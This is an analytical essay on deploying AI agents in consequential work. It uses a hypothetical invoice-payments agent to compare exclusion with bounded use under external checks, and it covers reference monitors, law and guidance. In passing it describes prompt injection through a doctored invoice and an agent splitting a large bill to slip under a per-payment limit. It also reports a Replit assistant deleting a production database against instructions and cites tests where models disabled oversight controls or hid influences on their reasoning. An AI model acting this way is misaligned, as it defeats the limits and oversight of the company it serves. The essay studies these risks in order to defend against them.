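# AI agents in high-stakes work: enforceable limits or exclusion

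## AI agents, consequential work and the two positions

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through other software and uses the result to choose the next. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mail system and the bank account can send the reply and pay the supplier. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) find in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that agents are already at work in healthcare coordination, software development, legal document processing and company administration.

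Companies have automated payments for decades using programs in which a programmer wrote every branch in advance. An AI agent's model instead generates the steps as it runs, and the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Some people conclude that agents should stay out of work where errors have serious consequences. Others would allow them to do this work if something other than the model enforces limits on their actions and people can monitor them.

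### One invoice, step by step

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent handles 400 invoices each working day, averaging £2,500, so it pays out about £1 million a day. Without any controls, it gets 1% of the invoices wrong, an average of four a day, worth £10,000 if they are of average size. If the errors were independent, fewer than two days in a hundred would pass without one.

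An email arrives with an invoice for £2,480 from a printing firm. The harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles a block of text called the context. It contains the company's standing instructions (match every invoice to a purchase order, pay nothing above £10,000), the email, the text of the invoice, and whatever the agent's memory holds about this supplier from earlier jobs, perhaps that it tends to send invoices twice. This text is the model's only information about the invoice. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, point out that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of the context, so a model can follow an instruction hidden in the invoice as if the company had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

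The model processes the context and produces text, which may include a tool call, a single request by the agent to other software in a fixed form that the harness recognises. The first call looks up the purchase order. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The order is for £2,480, which matches the invoice. A second call fetches the firm's bank details from the company's records, and the account number there differs from the one on the invoice. The firm may have changed banks, or a thief may have altered the invoice. The model can now output a call that emails the firm, sets the invoice aside for a clerk, or pays. If it pays, the harness sends the amount and the new account number to the bank's software, which makes the payment. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another call, or when the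 harness reaches a cap on the number of rounds. Yagubyan (2026) set that cap at ten in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*.

Only the last step, the payment, did more than move text around. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes agents as combining "probabilistic reasoning with deterministic external effects". Here, the agent's decision to pay the invoice was probabilistic, and the payment was the deterministic effect.

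### Why the same invoice can end differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Suppose that, given the unfamiliar account number, the model assigns a 97% probability to calling a clerk and 3% to making the payment. Out of a hundred identical invoices, it would then pay about three to the new account.

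A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, sent an open model the same request a thousand times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers, which can change which token is likeliest when two are nearly tied. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all thousand answers were identical. In a separate speed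 test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software did in 26. A company could therefore get repeatable answers by accepting slower processing, at least where it runs the model itself.

An agent can diverge at every turn of the loop. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools, at the usual temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeat runs scored 0.87 for which tools the agent called in which order, and 0.69 for the details it passed to them. With vague requests, the second score fell to 0.52. Yagubyan calls the variation in details benign because it did not predict failure. This is plausible for a benchmark of contact lookups and calendar entries, where much of the variation was in search phrases and date formats. In a payment, the details are the amount and the account number, so the finding needs a new test before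 anyone applies it there.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks in several paraphrases. Many of the models still did better or worse depending on the phrasing, though the latest showed modest gains. They also ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. In their simulated customer-service work, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund, which is worryingly close to the payments agent's daily work. The study covers models up to mid-2026, so its figures may overstate or understate the reliability of the newest ones.

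A fully repeatable model would not settle the matter. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats a deterministic agent as the special case of a random one that always makes the same choice, and that choice can be wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put 200 questions to four models, ten times each. On between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took only one or two routes across its ten runs and its usual answer was marked wrong. Some of those answers were right but spelled differently from the key, so the true share is a little lower. The payments agent might make this kind of error with a Danish supplier who writes 2.480,00, if the model reads it as 2.48 on every invoice. The four daily errors could then all come from that one supplier. Repeatability would help by making such a fault easier to find and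 reproduce, but it guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and tomorrow's invoices are new.

### Enforceable and observable limits

A consequential workflow is a sequence of work in which an error can cause serious or irreversible harm to people, money, rights or infrastructure. Reading an invoice is harmless in itself, but it is part of a consequential workflow when it leads to a payment. Average error rates reveal little about the risk in such work because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. For example, three of the payments agent's four daily errors might be bills paid a week early, and the fourth a transfer to a thief. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) rank an agent's tools by what they can affect. They put payments on the top level, among the changes that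 are hard to undo, and drafts and pending records one level lower. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recall.

A control boundary is a stated limit on what an agent may do, with a means of holding the agent to it. The limit is enforceable if something outside the model applies it, so that it holds whatever the model outputs. An agent's behaviour is observable if people or programs independent of the agent can see and reconstruct it, usually from a trace, the ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls and their effects. Díaz and colleagues ask for both enforceable limits and observable behaviour, and a company can easily have only one of them.

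If the £10,000 limit is only written in the agent's standing instructions, the agent can still pay out £50,000. A full trace would record the payment, but only after the bank had made it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A filter on the agent's output can fail in the same way because, as Sharma and Shah warn, the effect may already have occurred by the time the filter runs.

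Now suppose the bank's software enforces the limit by rejecting any payment above £10,000, but there is no record of the agent's actions. No wording on an invoice can get £50,000 out in one payment. But nobody learns that the agent tried forty times on Tuesday, or that it has begun to split a £54,000 bill into six payments of £9,000, each of which the bank accepts. The bank's rule is a simple execution check, a program outside the model that allows, refuses or refers each tool call before it takes effect. The check enforces only what its author wrote, which here limits the size of each payment but not the total paid on a bill.

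### From advice to acting alone

Designers can choose how much an agent does on its own separately from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent run without its user, and agency as the agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all night has high autonomy and low agency. The essay defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

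| Level | User's role | The payments agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the invoices and asks the agent to find an order or check a sum |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the day's run and seeks the clerk's advice along the way; the clerk can redirect it but not take over |
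| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares each payment and stops for a yes before money moves |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays; staff can read the log and hit an off-switch |

Level 1 is close to plain advice. At levels 2 and 3 the agent and a person share the work. Level 4 adds an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before acting, and at level 5 the agent acts alone. The essay raises the concern that people will rubber-stamp what they approve, and its recommendations for high-stakes work are more cautious than the five levels might suggest. It describes level 1 as well suited to high-stakes, expert work, level 4 as ideal for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, and level 5 as probably not worth the risk in most cases.

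The effect of the payments agent's 1% error rate depends on its level of autonomy. At level 1, the agent makes four bad suggestions a day for a clerk to catch, and at level 5 it makes four bad payments. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system. Safin and Balta add that the two scales trade off against each other. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and can only post briefings to a dashboard is a reasonable candidate for running alone, while one that files procurement contracts is, in their view, the hardest to deploy.

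### The positions

Exclusion is the position that agents should not do consequential work, at least for now. The case for it is that nobody can list in advance the ways a model may go wrong, strangers can write text that steers it, and the controls meant to contain it are new and have had little testing. Where harm is irreversible, other people bear it permanently while agents are tested. People and conventional software already do most of this work, so less is lost by waiting than enthusiasts suppose, and people may be entitled to have a human make some decisions, however accurate the machine. Exclusion rules put the position into practice through laws, policies or official advice that keep AI out of a kind of decision or work. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that risks to people rise with autonomy, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*,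 which security agencies from four other countries co-wrote in 2026, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Supporters of bounded use distrust the model much as supporters of exclusion do, but they would let it propose anything, provided that fixed checks outside it decide what takes effect. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe a design in which the model picks from a finite list of action types, a checker that contains no AI allows or denies the choice, and a trusted program makes the call only if the checker allows it. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls the model "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority". A check that compared account numbers with the company's records would have stopped the printing firm's payment,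 however persuasive the doctored invoice was. Bhattarai and Vu concede that such boundaries are necessary for security but not sufficient for safety, since an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. The payments agent could likewise pay a genuine supplier for a genuine order that never arrived. Supporters accept some residual risk (the chance and size of harm that remain after all controls have acted), as companies do with human clerks.

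A middle position is that agents should earn authority step by step. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) states the rule that "autonomy should increase only when controls become stronger". Arora and colleagues sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. Their hospital discharge agent may read a patient's chart by itself, may only propose draft instructions to a clinician, and may never sign the discharge order. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the permitted region a delegation envelope. The agent acts inside it, asks at its edge, and escalates or abstains beyond it, and more severe actions require more confidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's cautious guidance also recommends phased deployment with "graduated autonomy". Some developers already use similar limits. Of the 35 in *The Perils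 of Agency* (2026), seven restricted their agents' autonomy, for instance by requiring a user's approval, nine limited the data or tools the agent could reach, and one described replacing the adaptive agent with a predefined workflow. The weakness of this approach is that a good record at one level of authority may not carry over to the next. Thieves have little reason to attack an agent that can move £200, so a clean year at that level is weaker evidence than it seems about an agent that can move £10,000.

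Most of the disagreement is about facts that differ from one deployment to the next. Will the £10,000 limit hold against someone who writes an invoice to get around it, perhaps by splitting the bill? Could a person who did not build the agent work out afterwards why the printing firm's money went to the wrong account? If forty bad payments go out before anyone notices, how much can be recovered? Who has to show all this, the company, its software vendor or a regulator, and with what evidence? Defenders of bounded use think these questions can be answered well for any action that must pass through a check. Advocates of exclusion think they have been answered well for too few agents, and that until they are, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to connect the agent to the bank.

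## The argument for keeping agents out

The academic case for exclusion is narrower than the titles of its papers suggest. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with each increase moving some control from people to the model. They argue that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, but they view less autonomous agents more favorably.

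### The case against full autonomy

The team works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and its five-level scale measures how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the software only displays the model's text. At the second, the model picks between branches that a programmer wrote, for instance by sorting an email as an invoice or as something else. At the third, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, an agent runs in a loop, choosing each step and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it. The payments agent belongs on the fourth level. It decides when to look up an order, email a supplier or pay, but its developers limited it to those actions.

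The paper defines its fifth level, full autonomy, in two ways. The table of levels includes any agent that creates and executes code, which would cover every coding agent that runs its own tests. The main text requires that the agent be able to do this "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a sealed test environment. The narrower definition fits the argument better. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at the lower levels developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can block its contact with outsiders, while an agent that writes its own code can create security holes that nobody foresaw. The narrower definition therefore draws the line roughly where limits from outside the model stop holding, and supporters of bounded use would draw it there too.

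The premise that risk rises as people lose control rests on a sorting exercise. The team collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified 14 values in them, and judged how each would fare as autonomy increased. They judged that risk simply grows for privacy, safety and security, while benefits and risks grow together for efficiency and helpfulness to the user. For accuracy and consistency, they judged that more autonomy amplifies faults already in the model. The team didn't measure these effects, so the exercise can establish whether risk rises with autonomy but not how fast.

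There are credible reasons for these judgments. Errors compound over several steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish only about 90% of ten-step jobs correctly. Actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal data and then use it to find more victims. People also tend to trust a usually reliable system even when it is wrong. These problems can arise even if an agent doesn't write its own code, and the payments agent is exposed to all of them.

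The premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker, because in Mitchell and colleagues' own analysis some benefits grow all the way up the scale of autonomy. They answer people who want fully autonomous AI for its scientific or economic gains by insisting that humans should always keep some control, which restates their conclusion. It would be more defensible to argue that the last step to full autonomy adds little. A company can get most of what it wants from an agent that works with tools people chose, and letting the agent make its own tools creates a new kind of risk.

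The strongest historical example is a nuclear false alarm. According to the paper, computers wrongly indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, though its footnote cites a news article about a similar scare in 1979. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The computers could raise an alarm but could not launch anything, so the example is good evidence for keeping a person with independent information between a warning and a launch. It is weaker evidence about software in general, because it was chosen to show people catching a machine's mistake and leaves out cases where software detected human mistakes.

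Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy by a system's goals instead of its code. They borrow a scale from 1990 on which a system can achieve objectives that people set, adapt to changes in its environment, or develop its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Most of their 12 arguments concern what they call misaligned values. They cite tests in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable oversight controls, and others in which models left factors that had influenced them out of their written reasoning. The remaining arguments cover threats to human existence, security holes, job losses, blind trust and the growing number of incidents.

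Adewumi and colleagues take their incident figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which counts AI harms reported in the news. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then climbed past 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and both use and press coverage of AI were growing fast. The risk per use could therefore have fallen while the count rose. The arguments about hidden goals are stronger, because they apply however well a system performs in ordinary work. Adewumi and colleagues similarly reject any time limit on their position because some of their arguments do not depend on the state of the technology.

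### Agents with partial autonomy

Neither paper excludes the payments agent, which writes no code and gets its goal of paying what the company owes from the company. Mitchell and colleagues say that semi-autonomous systems offer a more favourable balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on how people are involved. Adewumi and colleagues write that they are "not against autonomous AI" and leave developers in each field to decide what responsible oversight should involve. The only partly autonomous system that either team condemns is a lethal weapon without responsible oversight. Adewumi and colleagues think such a weapon threatens humanity's existence even if it does no more than adapt to its surroundings.

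The claim that risk rises with each level of autonomy applies to the payments agent too, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But it does not establish where to stop, because the savings also rise when the clerk no longer has to look at every invoice. Keeping agents out of payments altogether needs a further argument.

An article on the business and legal news site Mondaq argues that the human control both academic teams rely on cannot work for some agents. It ranks agents by consequence (what they can do) and complexity (roughly, whether a person can understand their operations in time). The author used to advise companies to keep a person in the loop and a kill switch at hand, but now thinks this is impossible when consequence and complexity are both high, because such agents work too fast, on too much data, and with outside systems that are often agents themselves. In 2026 the author judged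 that software able to watch these agents and report to people was at least a year away, and recommended that most companies hold back until it exists.

Payments are at the top of the article's scale of consequences, but the payments agent's work is fairly simple. A clerk can compare an amount, a purchase order and an account number in about a minute. The objection is much stronger against an agent that negotiates prices with suppliers' agents all night. One of the article's historical examples supports both sides. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Returning control to people can itself be dangerous, particularly if they have had little practice.

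### Low-risk tasks only

Government advice goes further than the academic papers. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also asked organisations to consider whether a repetitive process needed an agent at all, or whether they could simplify or drop the process instead.

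The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a procurement agent much like the payments agent. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because they record every action under the agent's own identity.

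On a plain reading, the low-risk rule excludes the payments agent, though perhaps not a version that only drafts payments. Yet the same agencies list 108 recommended practices, and some of them make sense only for agents doing riskier work. They recommend that organisations prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's approval. When the stakes are moderate, several agents should agree before one acts, and when they are high, a person should approve as well. Agents should also obtain temporary credentials for each privileged action.

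Part of the tension goes away because some of the controls are meant to keep agents in low-risk work. One practice is to make sure that an agent approved for such work cannot progress to riskier work by itself. But other practices allow an agent's role to expand. The agencies want continuous evaluation during a phased deployment, to determine when to widen an agent's scope and when to cut it back. They also tie their caution to the present state of the field, asking organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature".

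Reporters and officials have since differed in emphasis. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summed up the guidance as advice to use agents only where strictly necessary. But in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI and to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, issued interim advice for organisations that run agents with significant autonomy. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that for higher-risk uses the agency recommends human oversight, technically enforced limits and named people responsible for the agent. It also suggests running first experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have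 proved effective, so it does not appear to want such work forbidden.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), its edition of the joint guidance, still included the low-risk sentence after an update on 10 September. The guidance is most sensibly read as a staged opening in which the agencies have so far endorsed only the first stage. But they have not set out what would open the next one. They give no error rate, test or date, and they do not define "low-risk". The nearest thing to a criterion is the NCSC's statement, in its own summary of the guidance, that an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). That is a reasonable minimum, but a company could meet it with an agent that pays 1% of invoices wrongly.

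### How exclusion rules are written

Lawmakers can ban specific uses of AI outright. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

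The Illinois Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so whether it covers a product depends largely on how the company describes it. Besides safety, the Act's stated aims include protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). A more accurate chatbot would not remove the threat to those jobs and might increase it.

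A narrower approach is to allow AI in the work but reserve one decision for people. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), health insurers may use AI in reviewing requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issue, may do so. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, state law already reserved such decisions for licensed professionals, so legislators were extending an existing rule to AI.

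The California ban covers denials, delays and changes, but not approvals. This makes sense if the main fear is that a patient will wrongly go without care, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. For the payments agent, a wrong approval would be the more dangerous mistake. A company copying the California approach might let the agent hold any invoice it found suspicious but require a clerk to approve every payment to a new account.

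US law also reserves a decision about nuclear weapons for humans, but only through a statement of policy, which is much weaker than a prohibition. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions to use nuclear weapons. The section's heading, as listed in ETO AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, includes the phrase "Sense of Congress".

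A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would go further and essentially ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The same bill largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Legislators can evidently keep AI out of one decision while promoting its use in most of the work around that decision.

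Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still insist on human intervention and contest the outcome. The right protects individuals, so the payments agent would seldom trigger it when dealing with companies, though a self-employed plumber whose invoices it kept rejecting might have a claim. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI mostly permit a use and attach conditions.

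Engineers can also make exclusion part of how they choose a design. Arora and colleagues propose that before building an agent, a team fill in a short record showing that the task is open-ended, that someone can check progress, that harm can be bounded, and that the agent should beat the existing process by a margin fixed in advance. In their hospital example, the agent that coordinates discharges must cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. The record must also cover four conditions, any one of which disqualifies the agent: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the plan uses several agents only because the design looks neat.

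Among the paper's own examples, the discharge agent surprisingly passes the criteria although its mistakes could injure patients, while a code-review agent with no direct safety consequences fails because a single prompted model would do the job. The ban on high-stakes actions presumably does not apply to the discharge agent because a clinician must sign the discharge order, though the paper does not explain this. If so, the test applies to what the agent does and not to the importance of the work around it. The current payments agent would fail because bank transfers are hard to recall, but a version that prepared payments for a clerk could pass. Anyone proposing that version would still have to show that an ordinary program matching invoices to orders could not handle most of the 400.

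### Where exclusion breaks down

Several of these rules depend on a person making the decision, but that person may do little more than agree with the AI. In Illinois, a therapist can adopt an AI treatment plan after "review and approval", but the Act sets no standard for the review. At the hypothetical company, a clerk who approved all 400 invoices in a working day of seven and a half hours would have about 67 seconds for each. If the clerk accepted every recommendation, the agent would be autonomous in practice, even though the company still paid someone to approve invoices.

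In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders who bought them made the decisions. The ruling closes an obvious loophole, but applying it requires finding out how heavily people rely on a recommendation. A company could measure this by counting how often its clerks overrule the agent. A low count might only mean that the agent is usually right, so the company could also slip in a few invoices with known errors to see whether the clerks catch them.

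Staff may also use AI without permission. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment*, written for Irish public bodies, lists usage policies for AI tools "already used informally" among its immediate priorities. This suggests that other organisations have the problem too, though the assessment doesn't show how common it is. A clerk with 400 invoices to process and no approved agent might install one in a web browser, where it would act through the clerk's own bank login. The bank would see ordinary payments by an authorised employee. The company would have the risks of an agent with no execution check and no trace, and might not learn of the agent until money went missing.

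A ban that exists only as a staff policy is no more enforceable than a spending limit that exists only in an agent's instructions. To enforce it, the company has to control the machines and logins an agent could use, for example by having the bank accept payments only from managed computers on which staff cannot install software. This costs less than the full set of controls for a working agent, but supporters of exclusion sometimes write as though it were free.

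Finally, if agents are kept out, people still have to do the work, and they make mistakes too. Clerks pay invoices twice, misread amounts and fall for fraudulent emails about changed bank details. Listing only agents' failures compares them with a perfect clerk. Companies considering an agent are best placed to make the comparison with real clerks, because they can count the errors in their own past payments.

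### Comparing the agent with the clerk

The comparison fits in one line. Bounded use of an agent beats human work when

b − c > (p_a − p_h) · L

Here b is the benefit of using the agent instead of a clerk, c is the cost of the controls, p_a and p_h are the error rates of the agent and the clerk, and L is the average loss per error. All amounts are per invoice. The average net return is b − c − p_a · L with the agent and −p_h · L with the clerk, so the agent is the better choice if b − c > (p_a − p_h) · L. The right-hand side is the extra loss from the agent's errors, which is negative if the agent makes fewer errors than the clerk.

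Suppose a clerk costs £20 an hour and spends six minutes on each invoice, so the agent saves £2 per invoice. Suppose too that clerks get 0.4% of invoices wrong, or 1.6 a day, while the agent gets 1% wrong before controls. If each error loses the whole £2,500, the agent's errors on an extra 0.6% of invoices cost an average of £15 per invoice processed. That is £13 more than the agent saves, or £5,200 a day over 400 invoices, so the company should keep its clerks.

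| Case | p_a | b − c | (p_a − p_h) · L | Better choice, per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, whole payment lost | 1% | £2.00 | £15.00 | Clerks, by £13.00 |
| No controls, average loss £640 | 1% | £2.00 | £3.84 | Clerks, by £1.84 |
| Controls costing 50p halve the errors | 0.5% | £1.50 | £2.50 | Clerks, by £1.00 |
| Controls costing 50p stop four errors in five | 0.2% | £1.50 | −£5.00 | Agent, by £6.50 |

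The £640 average loss per error in the table assumes that three in four errors are bills paid early, at a cost of £20 each, and the fourth loses £2,500. The same mix applies to the clerks and the agent, which favours the agent if thieves find it easier to fool. The last two cases use a loss of £2,500 for every error. With controls at 50p, the agent breaks even at an error rate of 0.46%, so the controls have to stop at least 54% of its errors. The result also depends heavily on the clerks' error rate, p_h. If p_h were zero, the right-hand side of the last case would be £5 and the clerks would be £3.50 cheaper. An argument for exclusion that ignores human error can therefore reject an agent that makes half as many mistakes as the people it would replace.

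The formula assumes that savings can offset losses, but for irreversible harm they often cannot. If the agent had a one-in-100-million chance per invoice of emptying the company's £20 million account, the expected cost would be 20p an invoice, well below the £1.50 saving. At about 100,000 invoices a year, the company would save £150,000 annually in exchange for a one-in-1,000 chance each year of going bankrupt. Averages are a good guide when a company can absorb its losses and keep collecting the savings, but bankruptcy would end the savings too. Some owners would take that risk and others would not, and the formula cannot settle which choice is right.

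The sum is even less helpful when the harm falls on someone other than the party who benefits. A patient who wrongly goes without treatment does not share in the insurer's savings, and no amount of money may make up for the loss. Adding the insurer's savings, b, to the patient's loss, L, treats them as one party. California's law does not combine them, and its rule applies however low the software's error rate becomes. The GDPR right does not depend on accuracy either. The case for exclusion is strong here, because its supporters can accept that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still object to it making the decision.

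The formula also gives no answer when p_a is unknown. If the agent's true error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the right-hand side for a £2,500 loss runs from −£7.50 to £40, and the company cannot tell whether the agent would save or lose money. Counting errors in a trial narrows the range, but the measured rate may not hold afterwards. A thief who finds wording that fools the agent can send it in a hundred invoices, and a model update can change the agent's behaviour overnight. The clerks' error rate drifts too, but clerks rarely all start making the same mistake at once.

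These gaps correspond to two of the conditions that Arora and colleagues treat as disqualifying: irreversible actions and outcomes that nobody can verify. Exclusion is a sensible default in both cases, because the company gives up a saving it can estimate to avoid a loss of unknown size. Exclusion is harder to defend where errors are recoverable and easy to count, because a company can let the agent handle small payments, record its mistakes and put the result into the formula. Where errors are irreversible, the company would have to cause harm to measure how often it happens, so the evidence must come from simulations, past records or an agent whose proposals are not carried out.

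## What a check outside the model can guarantee

A company cannot safely measure how often its agent would empty the bank account, but it may not have to if a program between the agent and the bank blocks the payments that would empty it. Computer security researchers have studied such programs since the early 1970s and have worked out quite precisely which rules the programs can enforce.

### The reference monitor

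In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified work on the same computers and let people with different clearances use them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that no commercial system was fit for this. The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts, who could write programs to take over the machine. Locks and guards don't stop someone who already has access. An AI agent that has read a thief's invoice is in a similar position, since the company gave it a login and a stranger may be steering it.

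The usual test at the time was to have a "tiger team" try to break in, and then to repair any flaws it found. No known team had failed, but Anderson pointed out that a failure would not prove a system secure, since a better team might have succeeded. The panel wanted a mechanism that people could check completely, and proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks a list of what the program's user may do and refuses anything not on the list.

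The panel set three conditions for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch it off. Every request must go through it, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test in full, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and can't be bypassed.

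One Honeywell computer of the period met none of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read a file, and the operating system ran with that protection switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

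A check on the payments agent can fail the same conditions in more ordinary ways. The bank's software may reject every transfer above £10,000, but if the agent can also use a company card saved on a supplier's website, the rule doesn't apply to purchases made there. If the agent can edit the file that holds the limit, or the table that records approvals, the monitor is not tamper-proof. The size condition is easier to meet, since a program that compares an amount with a limit takes a few dozen lines. A second language model that judges whether a payment looks reasonable may well be useful, but nobody can verify it in this sense, and the text of an invoice can steer it too.

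Anderson also listed the idea's assumptions: the system has identified its users correctly, the equipment is physically secure and works properly, and nobody is tampering with the communication lines. Even a perfect monitor will apply the payments agent's permissions to anyone who has stolen the agent's password.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what even a perfect monitor could enforce. The monitors it considers watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, but no information about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

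Let σ be a run, meaning a sequence of steps that may be finite or endless. Let σ[..i] be its first i steps, and let τ be any continuation. A rule is a set G of permitted runs, and it is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. An unapproved payment of £50,000 is such a violation. The term is narrower than everyday "safety", but it also covers rules that may not make anyone safer, such as a ban on payments on Tuesdays.

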